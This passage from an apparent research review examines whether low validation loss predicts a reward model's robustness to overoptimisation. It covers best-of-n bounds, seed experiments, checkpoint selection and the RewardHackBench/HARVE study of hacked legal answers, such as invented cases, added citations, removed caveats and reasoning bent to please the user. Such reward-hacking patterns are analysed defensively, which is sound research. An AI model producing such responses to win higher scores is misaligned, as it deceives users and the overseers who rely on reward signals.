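| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

At n = 50, the bound 2ne equals the whole range of the gold reward, so it rules out no possible loss. Even a bound of ne allows a loss of half the range. The loss in the example is fairly close to ne at small n, so a better proof could not remove the bound's growth with n.

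The loss grows this way because the error is concentrated in a few responses. If no error exceeded 0.01, the loss could not exceed 0.02 for any n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight than e does. The reward-model error term in its bound is proportional to √n times this quantity, and the paper constructs cases in which the loss does grow with n at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) defines an adjustable measure that ranges from the mean squared error to the square of the largest error. Plain best-of-n corresponds to the square of the largest error.

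Ranking accuracy gives a different kind of guarantee, which concerns the win rate of best-of-n. This is the chance that the chosen response beats a fresh sample from the original policy. Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the win rate according to the reward model differs from the true one by at most n times the share of misordered pairs, meaning pairs of the policy's responses that the reward model and the gold reward order differently. If 20% of pairs are misordered, the bound reaches 100 percentage points at n = 5 and so excludes nothing. The larger reward model of Eisenstein and colleagues disagreed with about 20% of human labels on the summarisation task, although noise in the labels probably explains part of that.

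Sriraman and Block also prove that a small ranking error does not limit the loss in average gold reward. A win rate counts a slightly worse response and a dangerous one the same, so a checkpoint chosen for its accuracy may still make rare but severe mistakes.

For reinforcement learning, the corresponding bound depends on λ. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes a response at most exp(1/λ) times as likely. With λ = 1 and an average error of 0.01, the same argument limits the loss to 0.054, measured in gold reward minus the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the bound is too loose to rule out any possible loss. Typical reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so even the guarantee at λ = 1 would require the developer to clip them.

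### From validation loss to average error

The error e in the bound is measured against the gold reward on responses from the policy, whereas the validation loss is measured against judges' labels on responses in the preference data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a simplified model of reward learning, and evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy instead of the reward model's prediction error on the original distribution.

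Even under ideal conditions, the loss would have to be extremely low to guarantee a small e. Suppose the validation pairs come from the policy itself, and judges choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from a gold reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the reward model's error in the gap between two scores. If the true and predicted gaps both lie between −1 and 1, the error raises the expected loss on a pair above its minimum, reached at δ = 0, by between 0.098 · δ² and 0.125 · δ², or roughly a tenth of δ².

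A typical gap error of 0.01 therefore raises the loss by only about 0.00001 nats above the label-noise floor. A loss of 0.01 above the floor, which many developers would consider excellent, is compatible with a typical gap error of about 0.3. If e is also about 0.3, ne is about 0.6 at n = 2. A developer cannot measure such small differences from the floor, because the floor's exact value is unknown and, with 1,000 validation pairs, chance alone typically moves the average loss by about 0.01.

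### One comparison in a thousand

The three-response example from Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, is a three-armed bandit, a standard simplified problem in which a policy chooses among three options, or arms. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of arms 1 and 2 but only one of arms 1 and 3. Arm 3 is worse than arm 1 but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the data contain no other comparison involving arm 3 to offset the result, so fitting the reward model fully raises arm 3's estimated reward above the others' without limit.

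Zhu and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any dataset of more than 500 pairs, a three-armed problem in which full fitting makes the expected loss arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 9%. The 9% comes from multiplying the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once (at least 36%) by the chance that the wrong arm wins (at least 26%). In the same problem, a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses an arm worth 0 instead of 1.

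The expected loss would reveal this error, but a developer sees only an estimate from a finite validation set. If 100 validation pairs come from the same distribution, they include the rare comparison with probability

1 − (1000/1001)^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Even if the validation set includes a rare pair, the judge may again prefer arm 3, which would make the wrong score look right. The set has about a 7% chance of containing at least one correctly labelled rare pair. The developer would need around 3,000 validation pairs for a 95% chance of including the rare comparison. Real preference data probably contain many rare kinds of comparison, and a validation set of that size would still miss some of them.

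### When early stopping limits the error

Stopping early can prevent the wrong preference even if the validation set has no rare pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if all arms start with equal scores, the first gradient step moves each score in proportion to the arm's wins minus its losses. Suppose arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with arm 3. After one step, the scores are in the ratio 461 : −462 : 1, with arm 1 far ahead of arm 3 because arm 3 has only one win.

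If training continues in very small steps, the gap between arms 1 and 2 comes within 1% of its final value fairly soon. Arm 3 overtakes arm 1 only after about fifty times as many steps. Any checkpoint between these two points has learned the common comparison but still ranks arm 1 first. Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, relies on the same difference in speed.

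The lowest-loss rule does not reliably pick a checkpoint from before arm 3 takes over. When every validation pair compares arms 1 and 2, the loss depends only on the gap between those two arms, which has almost stopped changing by then. In this example, whether the rule protects against arm 3 depends on how many of the 100 validation pairs arm 1 happens to win. If arm 1 wins only 70, the gap that minimises the loss is slightly narrower than the final one, so the loss is lowest early in the run and the rule picks a harmless checkpoint. If arm 1 wins 76, the loss keeps falling by minute amounts until the end, and the rule picks the last checkpoint.

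A fixed limit of one epoch would be more dependable in this example, but only because the error comes from a single pair, the scores start out equal, and each arm has its own score. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so it may learn a rare preference much sooner if the response resembles common ones. If the network overrates a response from the start, stopping early leaves that error in place. Stopping early also keeps down the scores of rare responses that are actually good.

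### What follows for choosing a checkpoint

A low validation loss can guarantee limited damage from optimisation only if the validation pairs resemble the policy's responses, the labels follow the gold reward, and optimisation is weak, as in best-of-4. Even then, the loss must be so close to the lowest achievable value that a developer could not verify it. Without these conditions, a developer can still reasonably infer that the checkpoint predicts judges' choices well on data similar to the validation set, and that errors that are both common and large are unlikely. The loss does not limit how badly the checkpoint scores responses that are rare or absent in the validation set.

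A developer choosing between two checkpoints only needs to know which is better, which requires less than a guarantee. But the checkpoint with the lower upper bound on damage can still do more damage. The reward model from the best-of-n table scores 99% of responses correctly and gives the flawed 1% a score of 1. Another checkpoint might score the flawed responses correctly at 0, but give each ordinary response 0.6 or 1.0 at random instead of 0.8. Its average error would be about 0.20, compared with 0.01 for the first model. On validation pairs from the policy itself, with noise as in the Bradley-Terry model, its expected loss would be about 0.010 above the floor, compared with 0.002 for the first model.

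The lowest-loss rule would keep the first checkpoint, which loses 0.32 in gold reward at n = 50. The other checkpoint loses no gold reward, because it never ranks a flawed response above an ordinary one and all ordinary responses are equally good. Theory does not settle how often real training runs produce two checkpoints like these.

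## Experiments that compare validation loss with overoptimisation

Several research groups have trained sets of reward models, measured how well each one predicts held-out preferences, and then optimised policies against them. Their results seem to conflict. A lower validation loss tends to go with a higher gold reward after optimisation when the reward models differ greatly in size or amount of training data, but it seems to be a poor predictor of robustness when they differ only in random seed. The losses varied much more in the first kind of experiment, which may explain most of the conflict.

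### The equal-loss hypothesis

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in language models. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
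2. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the comparisons, and used the other 10,000 to compute the validation loss.
3. They optimised a policy against each reward model, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

These labels contain no random flips, so the label-noise floor is zero. In this respect the data are much cleaner than human preferences.

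One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a remark about tornadoes, which raised the reward model's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. At n = 30,000, the choice was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold model evidently makes mistakes when judging riddles.

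Averages over many prompts are much smoother. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward improves at first, and b describes how quickly overoptimisation cancels the improvement. In best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a / (2b). The value of b fell smoothly as the reward models grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a smooth gain in robustness.

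They also hypothesised that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If so, a developer could judge a reward model's robustness from its validation loss alone. To test this, they trained reward models with many combinations of size and amount of data, and plotted each model's validation loss against the gold reward from best-of-1,000, where the KL is about 5.9 nats. They describe the result as "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis and give no correlation coefficient.

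The evidence is even weaker for a developer, who has to choose a checkpoint from among individual reward models. Most points in the plot are averages over several seeds, which hides differences between models trained in the same way.

The gold reward at a single value of n also depends on both the reward model's robustness and its usefulness. If a reward model gave random scores, the gold reward would stay at the policy's average for every n. The model would never overoptimise, but its high validation loss and low gold reward would still fit the expected trend. The experiment included models close to this, because reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Comparing the values of n at which the gold reward peaks, or how far it falls afterwards, would test robustness better.

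### More epochs or more data

Gao and colleagues considered whether the models with little data had simply trained for too few steps. They therefore compared one epoch on 2,000 comparisons with four epochs on the same 2,000, and with one epoch on 8,000. The last two take the same number of steps. The losses are averages over reward models of different sizes:

| Training | Validation loss | Improvement on chance (0.6931) |
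|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 2,000 comparisons | 0.6861 | 0.0070 |
| 4 epochs, 2,000 comparisons | 0.6839 | 0.0093 |
| 1 epoch, 8,000 comparisons | 0.6549 | 0.0383 |

Two results fit the equal-loss hypothesis. Training for three more epochs on the same data lowered the loss by only 0.002 and left the gold reward unchanged, while training on four times as much data lowered the loss by 0.031 and improved the gold reward substantially.

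The comparison between one and four epochs is also the closest this study comes to comparing two checkpoints of one run. If the learning rate followed the same schedule, the one-epoch model roughly matches the four-epoch run's checkpoint a quarter of the way through. Choosing the lowest validation loss would have kept the later model, with no benefit or harm.

However, all three losses are close to chance. A model that gave every judge's choice a probability of 52% would have a loss of about 0.654, slightly better than the best of the three. These models had learned very little about the gold model's preferences, so we can infer little from the test about a well-trained reward model that starts to overfit in its third or fourth epoch.

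### Five reward models that differ only in seed

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models, including a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They found the same general trends: gold rewards were higher with larger reward models and with more training data. In an appendix, they examined five reward models of 44 million parameters, trained with different seeds on the same data without label noise. The seed determined only the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

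The researchers trained each reward model for five epochs of 359 steps, then used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The reward model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation, whereas others with lower losses did. They concluded that the small variation in loss "is not predictive" of robustness to overoptimisation.

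This shows that the reward model with the lowest loss isn't always the most robust, but it is poor evidence about how often the two differ. The paper doesn't report a correlation between loss and robustness, and five models are too few to estimate one. A correlation of 0.2 in a sample that small would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.83 to 0.92. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would take nearly 200 reward models.

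Overoptimisation was also mild under these conditions. Coste and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that they struggled to observe it in best-of-n without label noise, even with thousands of samples. Whether a reward model counts as robust may therefore depend on a small dip at the end of its curve. More label noise or a larger n could have changed which of the five models counted as robust.

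### Restriction of range

The trend across sizes and the counterexample among seeds are compatible, because a correlation can be strong over a wide range of values and weak over a narrow one. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For example, age predicts reading ability well across a primary school but poorly among children born in the same month, because their ages hardly differ and other influences matter more.

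Suppose that, across a varied set of reward models, low validation loss has a correlation of r with high gold reward after optimisation. Loss then accounts for a fraction r² of the variance in gold reward. Everything else, such as which rare responses a model happens to overrate, accounts for the remaining 1 − r².

Now take a narrower set of reward models whose losses have a standard deviation only u times as large. The part of the variance that comes from the loss shrinks to r²u², while the rest stays at 1 − r². The correlation in the narrower set is the square root of the loss's share of the new total:

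r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The table uses r = 0.9, an illustrative value that is probably generous. The last column assumes normal distributions.

| u | Correlation in the narrower set | Chance that the lower-loss model of two has the higher gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 53% |

At u = 0.1, choosing the one of two models with the lower loss is only slightly better than choosing at random. If a developer trained ten such models independently and kept the one with the lowest loss, its gold reward would on average be about 0.31 standard deviations above the group's mean. Keeping the one with the highest measured gold reward would give an average of about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

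The formula assumes that a given difference in loss has the same effect in both sets, which may be wrong. More training data probably lowers the loss by improving the rankings, but a different seed might lower it partly by changing the size of the score gaps, which has no effect on best-of-n. The correlation among seeds could then be zero, and five models are too few to distinguish zero from 0.20.

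Neither study optimised against successive checkpoints of one run. Coste and colleagues plotted validation loss throughout training, but their best-of-n results show a single curve for each reward model. Over a whole run, the loss varies from about 0.69 at the start to its minimum, and it easily separates barely trained checkpoints from useful ones. Choosing between checkpoints near the minimum is harder because their losses are so close, perhaps 0.57 and 0.58. But these checkpoints share the same seed and data, so the other influences on their gold rewards may vary less too, and the correlation among them could be stronger than the formula predicts.

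### Similar accuracy, different responses

The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, 25 validation-selected checkpoints for each task and size, allow both a wide and a narrow comparison. These are the results for summarising Reddit posts:

| Size of reward models | Validation accuracy (mean and standard deviation) | Mean gold reward, best-of-64 | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
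|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | −0.24 | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 0.28 | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 0.59 | 43% | 26% |

Accuracy and gold reward both rise with model size, including on the dialogue task, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.5% to 69.2% and gold reward from best-of-32 rose from 0.60 to 0.73 to 0.81. This agrees with the trend Gao and colleagues found, although the larger models may have other advantages that accuracy does not measure.

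Reward models of the same size have almost the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points over the two preference tasks. But when two of the largest models with different pretraining seeds chose from the same 64 summaries, they agreed only 26% of the time. That is well above the 1.6% expected from random choice, but far below what their accuracies suggest. The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the preference data determine a reward model's accuracy on similar data but not its behaviour on other responses.

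With the largest reward models, about a quarter of the apparent improvement from best-of-64 selection disappeared when a model with a different pretraining seed scored the summaries. The summaries averaged 0.67 before selection. A model's own choices averaged 2.88 by its own scores, 2.63 by the scores of models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 by the scores of models with other pretraining seeds. The share lost was about the same at n = 2, so the gap between a model's own scores and those from other pretraining seeds grew in proportion to the apparent improvement, from 0.15 points at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64.

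Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, particularly when they had different pretraining seeds and the KL penalty was weak. The researchers measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 training steps and comparing how the reward models ranked them.

Two reward models that disagree can still be equally robust, though. They may choose different summaries of equal quality, or overrate different kinds of response to the same extent. Eisenstein and colleagues report the average gold reward for each group of 25 but not for each model, so we can't tell whether the more accurate models in a group were also more robust.

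Their figures give a rough idea of a realistic value for u. Accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points over all 75 summarisation models, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 within one size. This puts u between about 0.13 and 0.33. At those values, an overall correlation of 0.9 would fall to between 0.25 and 0.57. The calculation uses accuracy in place of loss. Gao and colleagues' reward models covered a thousandfold range of sizes and also varied in training data, so u for seeds in their experiment may well be smaller.

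Reward models with similar overall accuracy can differ more on responses whose style is misleading. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model with five seeds and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in several styles. When the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy averaged 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds. When the incorrect response had the richer style, accuracy averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, four times as large. Accuracies near 50% naturally vary more than those near 90%, but for independent pairs this would make the standard deviation only about 1.5 times as large. Both standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from five seeds.

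Wang, Donoway and Murfet then changed the weights of the training pairs to make the reward model rely less on style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on pairs with a misleading style and fell by 14.0 points on pairs where style helped. Overall accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 66.4%, so choosing the model with the higher overall accuracy would have narrowly favoured the original, even though the new model was much harder to mislead with length and formatting.

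*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bears more directly on the equal-loss hypothesis. Its reward models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters were about equally accurate on Reddit summaries when policy training began, but the smaller one lost accuracy substantially faster as the policy changed. Size therefore seems to affect robustness even when initial accuracy is about equal, contrary to what the hypothesis predicts. Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal loss, however, so the hypothesis could still be true.

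*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of varying quality. This is roughly consistent with accuracy being one of many influences on policy performance.

### Checkpoints of a single run

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, come closest to a test within one run. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs, which they built from users' votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Training lasted a single epoch, and they tested checkpoints along the way on several kinds of data:

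- On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy kept improving.
- On three sets of adversarial pairs, the loss fell steadily at all three model sizes. The rejected responses in these sets are often well written but contain a factual error, miss the question or leave something out.
- On three sets of general preferences, with labels from chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or even rose.

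The adversarial pairs resemble the pairs of gold and hacked responses described earlier, so these results suggest that later checkpoints resisted hacked responses better. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a StackExchange validation set would probably have picked a late one. With the chatbot users' votes as the validation set, the developer would have stopped much earlier and missed much of the improvement on adversarial pairs.

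Changes in held-out accuracy during training suggest why later checkpoints did better. Very early in the run, the reward model correctly classified 82% of the held-out pairs in which the preferred response was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose slowly throughout training. Early checkpoints relied on length more than the human votes justified, and this reliance weakened as training went on.

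Early checkpoints were vulnerable to hacks that exploit length but safe in the three-response example from Zhu and colleagues, so whether stopping early helps seems to depend on the flaw. A crude pattern that fits most of the data appears early and may fade with further training, while a quirk of a few training pairs appears late.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also optimised against the checkpoints. They used each one to select the best of 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy, then scored the selected responses on two automatic benchmarks. On Alpaca Eval, the best checkpoint of the 72-billion-parameter reward model came after 0.6 million training pairs, 4% of the way through the run. On Arena Hard, the selected responses kept improving until about 10 million pairs. With batches of about 10,000 pairs, these optima are roughly 60 and 1,000 steps into training.

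The responses chosen by later checkpoints were shorter on average. The instructions for Arena Hard's AI judge call for concise answers, whereas Alpaca Eval's judge picks the output that people would prefer, and its scores rise with length unless corrected. The two benchmarks serve as different gold rewards and have different best checkpoints, so no validation loss could have picked the best checkpoint for both.

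Unlike in a typical fine-tuning run, each later checkpoint in this study had seen new pairs, so the difference between checkpoints is more like that between training on 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons than that between training for one epoch and four. The study also used a single value of n, so its results can't show where overoptimisation begins. When the same researchers fine-tuned reward models on smaller datasets, they trained for at least two epochs and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

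There is less evidence about runs that repeat their data. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) describes experiments in which small language models learned to answer questions through reinforcement learning against reward models of varying accuracy. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, which the paper attributes to overfitting with the most accurate ones. If this holds more generally, the lowest-loss rule would tend to select checkpoints that have trained for too long. But the analysis selects the best policies from many evaluations, so if most of the reward models were moderately accurate, the best policy would probably have come from one of them by chance.

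The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes two pairs of reward models that differ only in their number of training epochs. The models in each pair share a starting model, preference data and learning rate. The paper's policy scores measure performance on other tasks after reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

| Reward model | Epochs | Benchmark score | Policy score, reinforcement learning | Policy score, best-of-n |
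|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two preference datasets | 1 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Trained on two preference datasets | 2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Trained on one preference dataset | 2 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| Trained on one preference dataset | 3 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |

A second epoch raised the benchmark score by 3.9 points but barely changed the policy's score after reinforcement learning and had little effect on the best-of-n score. A third epoch left the benchmark score almost unchanged, while the two policy scores fell by 0.5 and 1.0 points. These falls could easily be noise, since each row describes a single reward model. The table doesn't include validation losses, so it doesn't show which of these models the lowest-loss rule would have selected.

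## A test case: fine-tuning on hacked responses with the lowest-loss rule

In a fine-tuning experiment published in June 2026, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on hacked responses, which the overoptimisation experiments had not done. They fine-tuned eight published reward models and kept the checkpoint of each with the lowest validation loss. On the types of hacked response that each model handled worst, fine-tuning raised the gold-preference rate by only 6 or 7 percentage points on average. Their own method, HARVE, which edits the reward model's last layer without any training, raised the rate by more than 20 points.

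The lowest-loss rule may have caused some of this difference. But the two methods also used different data, changed different parts of the model and received different amounts of tuning.

### RewardHackBench

Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of gold and hacked responses. They made 784 of the pairs, which cover eight types of flaw in answers about law and compliance. The other 419 come from LLMBar, an older benchmark that tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows an instruction. These cover five more types, such as answers to a slightly different question and fluent answers with factual errors.

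A language model generated the pairs for six of the eight legal types, and existing benchmarks supplied the material for the other two (padded legalese and added citations). Liu and colleagues then accepted, revised or rejected each pair. They wanted every hacked response to contain one flaw and otherwise match the gold response in length, structure and tone.

| Legal type | Pairs | Flaw in the hacked response | Models with this among their worst types |
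|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | 89 | Cites cases that do not exist | 2 of 8 |
| Padded legalese | 99 | Adds legal jargon without substance | 2 of 8 |
| Added citations | 96 | Adds citations that do not support the point | 7 of 8 |
| Missing elements | 100 | Omits part of a legal test | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed burden | 100 | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 0 of 8 |
| Reasoning to please | 100 | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 2 of 8 |
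| Disclaimers | 100 | Replaces the answer with legal disclaimers | 2 of 8 |
| Missing caveats | 100 | Removes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 8 of 8 |

For every legal type, the hacked responses have on average between 0.5% fewer and 5.6% more words than the gold ones. The difference is larger in tokens, which are what a reward model processes, because a case citation has few words but many tokens. In the training pairs with added citations, the hacked response is 28 to 43 tokens longer on average, depending on the model's tokeniser. A reward model that simply favours longer responses could fail on these pairs.

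Some pairs also differ in more than the intended flaw. In the earlier tenant example, the hacked answer adds an invented case but also drops most of the procedural advice, such as filing a court response on time. A reward model could score the gold answer higher because it includes that advice, without detecting the invented case.

Before fine-tuning, the eight models scored the gold response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. The lowest rate in the earlier table was GRM-Llama-3.2's 21.4% on missing caveats, or 15 of 70 pairs. That is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be explained by sampling error alone, so this model consistently rewards unjustified certainty.

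Liu and colleagues divided the legal pairs into 157 for training, 79 for development and 548 for testing. All the LLMBar pairs went into the test set, which brought it to 967 pairs.

### How they fine-tuned the reward models

The fine-tuned models serve as baselines, the simpler methods that a new method has to beat. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of each reward model, one on the 3:1 mix of general and hacked pairs described earlier (628 pairs in total) and one on the 5:1 mix (942 pairs). The general pairs came from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

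They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix:

W′ = W + (s / r) · B · A.

W is the original matrix, A and B are much smaller matrices, r is their rank, and s is a scaling constant. Liu and colleagues set r to 16 and s to 32. At that rank, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. They applied LoRA to all the linear layers but froze the reward head, the model's last layer.

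Both versions trained for three epochs in batches of 16, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. That comes to about 118 steps for the 3:1 mix and 177 for the 5:1 mix. The published settings don't include how often checkpoints were saved. If they were saved once per epoch, there were three to choose from.

### How HARVE edits the reward head

All eight models have a linear reward head, so the score is r = w · h, where h is the model's internal representation of the prompt and response and w is a fixed vector of weights. If hacked responses tend to differ from gold ones in a direction that w rewards, one can remove that direction from w. HARVE does this separately for each reward model:

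1. Score the 157 training pairs and find the three or four types with the lowest gold-preference rates. These are the model's target types.
2. In each target type, keep only the pairs in which the model scores the hacked response higher.
3. Subtract the gold response's representation from the hacked one's, and use these differences to estimate one direction for the type.
4. Replace the reward head w with w − a · Pw, where Pw is the part of w that lies within the space spanned by these directions, and a is the strength of the edit.

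This takes very little data. For each of the eight models, between 21 and 48 pairs passed the second step, and a few directions are based on only three pairs.

If each direction is the average difference between hacked and gold representations, the edit multiplies the hacked response's average lead in the selected pairs of that type by 1 − a. If that lead is 2 points, it falls to 1 point at a = 0.5 and to zero at a = 1, and at a = 2 the gold response leads by 2 points. A value above 1 penalises the direction that the original model rewarded. But the same direction may also help the model score ordinary responses, and Liu and colleagues found that large values could damage performance on either the hacked pairs or RM-Bench, a general benchmark. They tried values from 0 to 3 and picked one for each model.

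### Results on the target types

Averaged over the eight models, the gold-preference rate on target types was 62.3% for the originals, 68.0% and 69.6% for the two fine-tuned versions, and 86.2% with HARVE. The better fine-tuned version made about a fifth fewer errors than the originals, and HARVE made nearly two-thirds fewer.

These averages come from the paper's results table and do not match its text. Liu and colleagues write that HARVE gained 21.1 points over the originals and 13.7 over the stronger fine-tuned version, but the averages imply gains of 23.9 and 16.6. Both reported gains would fit a HARVE average of about 83.4%, so the text may describe an earlier set of runs. They also write that HARVE improved every model on the non-target types, but in the table three of the eight got worse. HARVE has a large advantage on the target types with either set of numbers, but its effect on other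 types is less consistent than they report.

A further experiment helps explain why partial fixes do so little. Liu and colleagues estimated a "style direction" by comparing long and short gold responses, then split each hacking direction into the part along this style direction and the remainder. Removing the style direction alone lowered the gold-preference rate on target types by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking comes from several features interacting.

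A simpler explanation is that the gold-preference rate counts only which response wins. For a single hacking direction, the two partial edits together remove exactly as much of the average lead as the full edit does. Suppose a hacked response leads the gold response by 2 points, 1 from style and 1 from the remainder. Either partial edit leaves the hacked response 1 point ahead, so the pair still counts as a failure. The full edit produces a tie, and a slightly stronger edit puts the gold response ahead.

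The same could have happened during fine-tuning, which can narrow the score gap between a hacked response and the gold response while the hacked one still scores higher. The fine-tuned models may therefore have improved more than their gold-preference rates suggest. The average score gaps would show whether they did.

Liu and colleagues did not use any of these models in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Their results cover only the pairs in the benchmark, and optimising a policy against a HARVE-edited model might expose other errors.

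### Differences between the two methods

The comparison gave HARVE several advantages:

| | Fine-tuned models | HARVE |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked pairs used | All 157 | The 21 to 48 that mislead the model in its target types |
| Types addressed | All eight legal types | The model's worst three or four |
| Part of the model changed | All linear layers except the reward head | Only the reward head |
| Choice of final version | Lowest validation loss | Gold-preference rate on target types, balanced against general performance |

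HARVE concentrates on the target types, while the fine-tuned models were also trained on types they already handled well. HARVE should therefore do best on the average over target types. The fine-tuned models did better than HARVE on some individual non-target types.

The last row concerns the lowest-loss rule. Liu and colleagues chose HARVE's strength by a measure close to the one they reported, but chose the fine-tuned checkpoints by a different one, validation loss. The experiment that removed whole directions gives a rough estimate of how much this helped HARVE. If it used a = 1 for every model, as the description suggests, HARVE gained 16.7 points without a tuned strength, and tuning added only about 4 to 7. HARVE would then have beaten the fine-tuned models even without tuning. The experiment does not show how much the fine-tuned models would have gained from a better choice of checkpoint.

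Training only the reward head may itself be an advantage. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared training only the head with training the whole model, using 8,000 preference pairs. The head-only model was less accurate on pairs like those in training (62.2% against 66.1%) but more accurate on a separate set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (68.8% against 65.1%). The two were almost equally accurate on another unfamiliar set. A developer who compared them only on familiar data would have kept the model that did worse on one of the two unfamiliar sets. Yang and colleagues say the advantage of training only the head can disappear with enough data, but Liu and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 pairs.

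### The unknown validation set

As the earlier calculation showed, the mix of validation pairs can determine which checkpoint the rule keeps. Liu and colleagues do not specify which pairs they used. They might have used general pairs, the 79 hacked pairs from the development set, or a mixture.

General pairs would be a particularly poor guide to choosing a checkpoint for one of the eight models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1. Its developer, Skywork, lists its training data as the same 80,000-pair collection from which Liu and colleagues drew their general pairs. The model would already have learned from any validation pairs drawn from this collection, so its loss on them would probably be low before fine-tuning began. Learning to resist hacked responses could then raise this loss, in which case the rule would favour an early checkpoint that had changed little.

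The model's scores can also be very far apart. In an arithmetic example on its model card, the correct answer scores 13.7 and the wrong one −9.2. The loss on that pair is about 10⁻¹⁰, so further training can hardly reduce it. If many general pairs have losses this small, the average loss depends almost entirely on the few pairs that the model ranks wrongly or by a small margin.

Skywork's filtering also makes the collection less useful for detecting hacks. For one of its sources, a set of adversarial safety prompts, Skywork kept only the pairs that an existing reward model ranked correctly. This probably removed some mislabelled pairs, but also pairs that fool reward models. The collection does include OffsetBias, a dataset made to counter biases in models that judge text, so it may still contain some responses that resemble hacked ones.

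Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent about how they chose HARVE's strength. In the main text, they report balancing performance on the target types against performance on RM-Bench. In the appendix, they report using only the development pairs and call the RM-Bench results out of sample, meaning that RM-Bench played no part in any choice. If the main text is right, HARVE's RM-Bench scores are somewhat too favourable. The bias is probably small, since they chose only one number per model. It could hardly explain the largest improvement, 20.7 points for RM-Mistral.

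The comparison would be fairer if HARVE's strength were also chosen by the lowest validation loss. Each value of a gives a slightly different reward model, so the rule can choose among them as it does among checkpoints. If the loss were measured on general pairs, the rule might well choose a value near zero and leave the model almost unedited, because the original training fitted w to predict general preferences. HARVE would then look much less effective, although the method would be the same.

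### Whether the training was too light

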